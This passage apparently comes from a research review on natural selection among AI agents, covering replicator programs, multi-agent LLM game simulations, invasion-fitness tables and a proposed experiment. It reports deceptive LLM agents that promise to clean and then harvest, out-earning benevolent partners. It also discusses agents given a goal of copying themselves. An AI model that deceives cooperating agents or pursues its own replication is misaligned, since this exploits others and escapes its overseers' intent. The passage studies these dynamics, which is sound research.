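The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could calculate, and the number of solved problems fell. A more compact replicator later took over. It needed only a few bytes to copy itself, which left room for calculation, and the number of solved problems rose. The compact type also withstood mutations better, so it took over even when there were no problems to solve, though more slowly.

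Selection here depended on both a fixed test and the mix of types. A program's own output determined whether it passed the test, but its spread also depended on whether its neighbours could overwrite it. The experiment shows that selection for replication can first reduce another ability and later support it. It doesn't establish (b), and it has no direct bearing on (c) because the programs had no goals.

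Even a clear score did not ensure that selection reached good solutions. When Cicala and colleagues gave each of 32 problems its own population, 32 times as large as a grid, the populations solved at most 15 problems. Grids that exchanged programs in about 5% of interactions did better, because solutions to easy problems provided starting points for harder ones. The programs also solved more of the hard problems when the system copied them than when they copied themselves. A breeder may therefore get better results on a chosen task than an open competition, because the programs can use all their space for the task.

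### Users who imitate successful users

Agents did affect each other's success in the simulation Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each assistant put either the group's welfare first (a collective attitude) or its own (a selfish attitude). The models had written many strategies for each attitude in advance, as computer code, and each user drew one.

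The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64:

- In the *public goods* game, a contribution doubled in value and the group shared it equally.
- In the *collective risk* game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed.
- In the *common pool* game, agents harvested a resource that could regrow only if enough of it remained.

After each generation, every user compared payoffs with one random user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

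1/(1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own))).

The payoffs π run from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of selection. At β = 1, a user copies an equally successful user half the time and one with the greatest possible advantage 73% of the time. At β = 4, the 73% rises to 98%. Users also occasionally switch model or attitude at random.

Willis and colleagues ran each case 100 times for 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

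| Game and group size | Most common type (β = 1) | Collective users (β = 1) | Welfare at β = 0.25 | Welfare at β = 1 | Welfare at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | Gemini, selfish | 40% | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Public goods, 64 | GPT, selfish | 11% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk, 4 | GPT, selfish | 18% | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Collective risk, 64 | GPT, selfish | 9% | 26% | 23% | 24% |
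| Common pool, 4 | Gemini, collective | 56% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Common pool, 64 | Claude, selfish | 19% | 24% | 15% | 8% |

The average payoff was lower under strong selection than under weak selection in four of the six cases, nearly the same in one and higher in one. Claim (a) therefore does not hold as a general rule for these agents.

Group size matters partly because contributors keep a larger share of the benefit in small groups. In the public goods game, contributing one unit returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of 4 but 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point out that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective agents, who then do well and attract imitators.

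The common pool game in small groups was the exception, and it shows that an instruction may reveal little about behaviour. Under strong selection, Gemini with the selfish attitude rose to 87% of users, yet welfare reached 94% because its selfish strategies left enough of the resource to regrow. Nobody told any assistant to replicate, and users did all the copying, so the experiment bears on (c) only indirectly. It shows that self-interested instructions often spread in large groups, but it does not show that a replication-maximizing goal would spread.

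How well each type did depended on the mix of types, but that doesn't refute (b), since one type may still win in every mix, as defectors do against cooperators. At β = 1, collective and selfish Gemini users each made up about two fifths of the population in the small-group common pool game. The shares varied too little between runs for each run to have ended with only one of the two. Each may have had an advantage when rare, but random switching of attitude, by about one user per generation, could also have kept both present.

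### Reading payoff tables as invasion tests

Two other studies provide enough information for a partial invasion test. If agents meet in random pairs and their payoffs set their growth rates, a newcomer's invasion fitness is its payoff against a resident minus a resident's payoff against another resident.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Three styles of prompt gave 12 combinations of model and prompt. In nine of them, the payoffs without random errors imply that cooperative agents can invade aggressive ones but not the reverse. In the other three, each type keeps the other out, a pattern that no fixed score for each type can represent. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a prompt that disguised the game as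 a real-world situation, a cooperative newcomer has an invasion fitness of −0.31 among aggressive agents, and an aggressive newcomer has −0.78 among cooperative ones.

Zúñiga Bolívar also simulated selection in populations of 12 agents. Gemini populations that had the disguised prompt and started with eight aggressive agents became entirely aggressive in 65% of runs, close to the 67% expected from chance alone. When they started with equal numbers of the three types, they became entirely aggressive in 24% of runs, below the 33% expected from chance. Aggressive agents were at a disadvantage in the balanced mix but not when they started as the majority, which is expected if each type resists the other. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a plain prompt, cooperative agents can invade, and only 12% of populations with an aggressive majority became entirely aggressive.

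Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, used one model, Gemma-3-12B, with neutral, deceptive or benevolent instructions. The agents played the same dilemma, exchanged messages, and had a 10% chance in each round that the system would reverse their move. Their average payoffs give these invasion fitnesses:

| Newcomer | Among neutral agents | Among deceptive agents | Among benevolent agents |
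|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Deceptive | −0.64 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Benevolent | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0 |

Taken at face value, the signs fit a fixed ranking of benevolent, neutral and deceptive, as (b) requires. But the value of +0.01 is too small to be reliable, and a benevolent population was stable in only 70% of the resampled payoff tables. If benevolent agents did replace neutral ones, selection would lower the average payoff from 2.33 to 1.90, contrary to (a), even though benevolent agents are instructed not to exploit anyone.

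Deceptive agents did much better in a second game, in which agents in groups of four could harvest apples or do the cleaning that kept the apples growing. When agents could send messages, a single deceptive agent earned 7.13 per round among three benevolent agents, who earned 1.38 each. It often promised to clean and then harvested instead. The benevolent agents could not exclude it from the harvest, whereas agents in the two-player game could refuse to cooperate with a deceiver.

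This second comparison only approximates an invasion test, because it compares a newcomer with the three residents in its own group, whereas nearly all residents in a large population would be in groups without a newcomer. A type that harmed its partners more than itself would out-earn them even if it earned less than residents elsewhere. This probably doesn't matter for the deceptive agents, because their lead was so large, but it could matter for a benevolent agent among neutral ones, which earned 2.17 against its partners' 2.07.

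Neither study counted copies that agents made, and both treated average payoffs as fixed while the mix changed, as did the calculation for agents that read each other's programs. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of cycles among programs, but an outside procedure selected those programs. A language model wrote them to crash each other in a shared computer memory. When each new program had to defeat as many as ten predecessors instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets fell by 77%. A program's success depended on its opponents, and the remaining cycles rule out ranking the programs in those sets by a fixed score.

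### The missing experiment

None of the experiments so far measured how many copies each type makes when it is rare in a population of each other type. This would require measuring invasion fitness for every ordered pair of types, or 30 pairs for six types, such as three models with two sets of instructions each. The experimenters would copy the agents exactly, so that no new types arise, and count each newcomer's copies while it is still rare. They should let the population size vary and record it along with average earnings. The resulting table would show any cycles, pairs that coexist and pairs in which each type keeps the other out. Running all the types together would then show whether the table predicts the outcome.

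Adding agents of the resident's own type, labeled so they can be tracked, would provide a control. Their average growth should be zero. If it isn't, the population hasn't settled or too many agents were added.

Detecting a small advantage would require many repetitions. Suppose the number of copies an agent leaves has a variance of 1, and a newcomer leaves 1.05 on average instead of 1. To make this difference twice the standard error, the experimenters would need to observe about 1,600 newcomers, or 160 introductions of ten agents each. Testing all 30 combinations would take 4,800 introductions. This would take little compute with simple strategies written as code, but a lot with agents that call a large language model for every decision.

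The same types should also compete under several kinds of crowding, such as falling prices and random removal, because either can reverse a ranking. Comparing population size and earnings before and after each takeover would test (a), and the results table would test (b).

For (c), the experimenters could give each agent running the same model one of two goals, such as making copies of itself or translating books. The two types would need equal skills and opportunities, and they would have to face some situations in which copying and translating conflict. If agents with the copying goal spread in those situations but not elsewhere, the goal itself would have caused the difference.

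Researchers could run invasion tests in some existing simulations. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents gather energy, reproduce, die and leave written records that later agents can use, so a population changes the conditions for its successors. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which offspring inherit a mutated average of two parents' attributes. To test invasion there, researchers would first have to replace this mixing with exact copying, because the offspring of a rare type and a resident would not be the same type as the rare parent.
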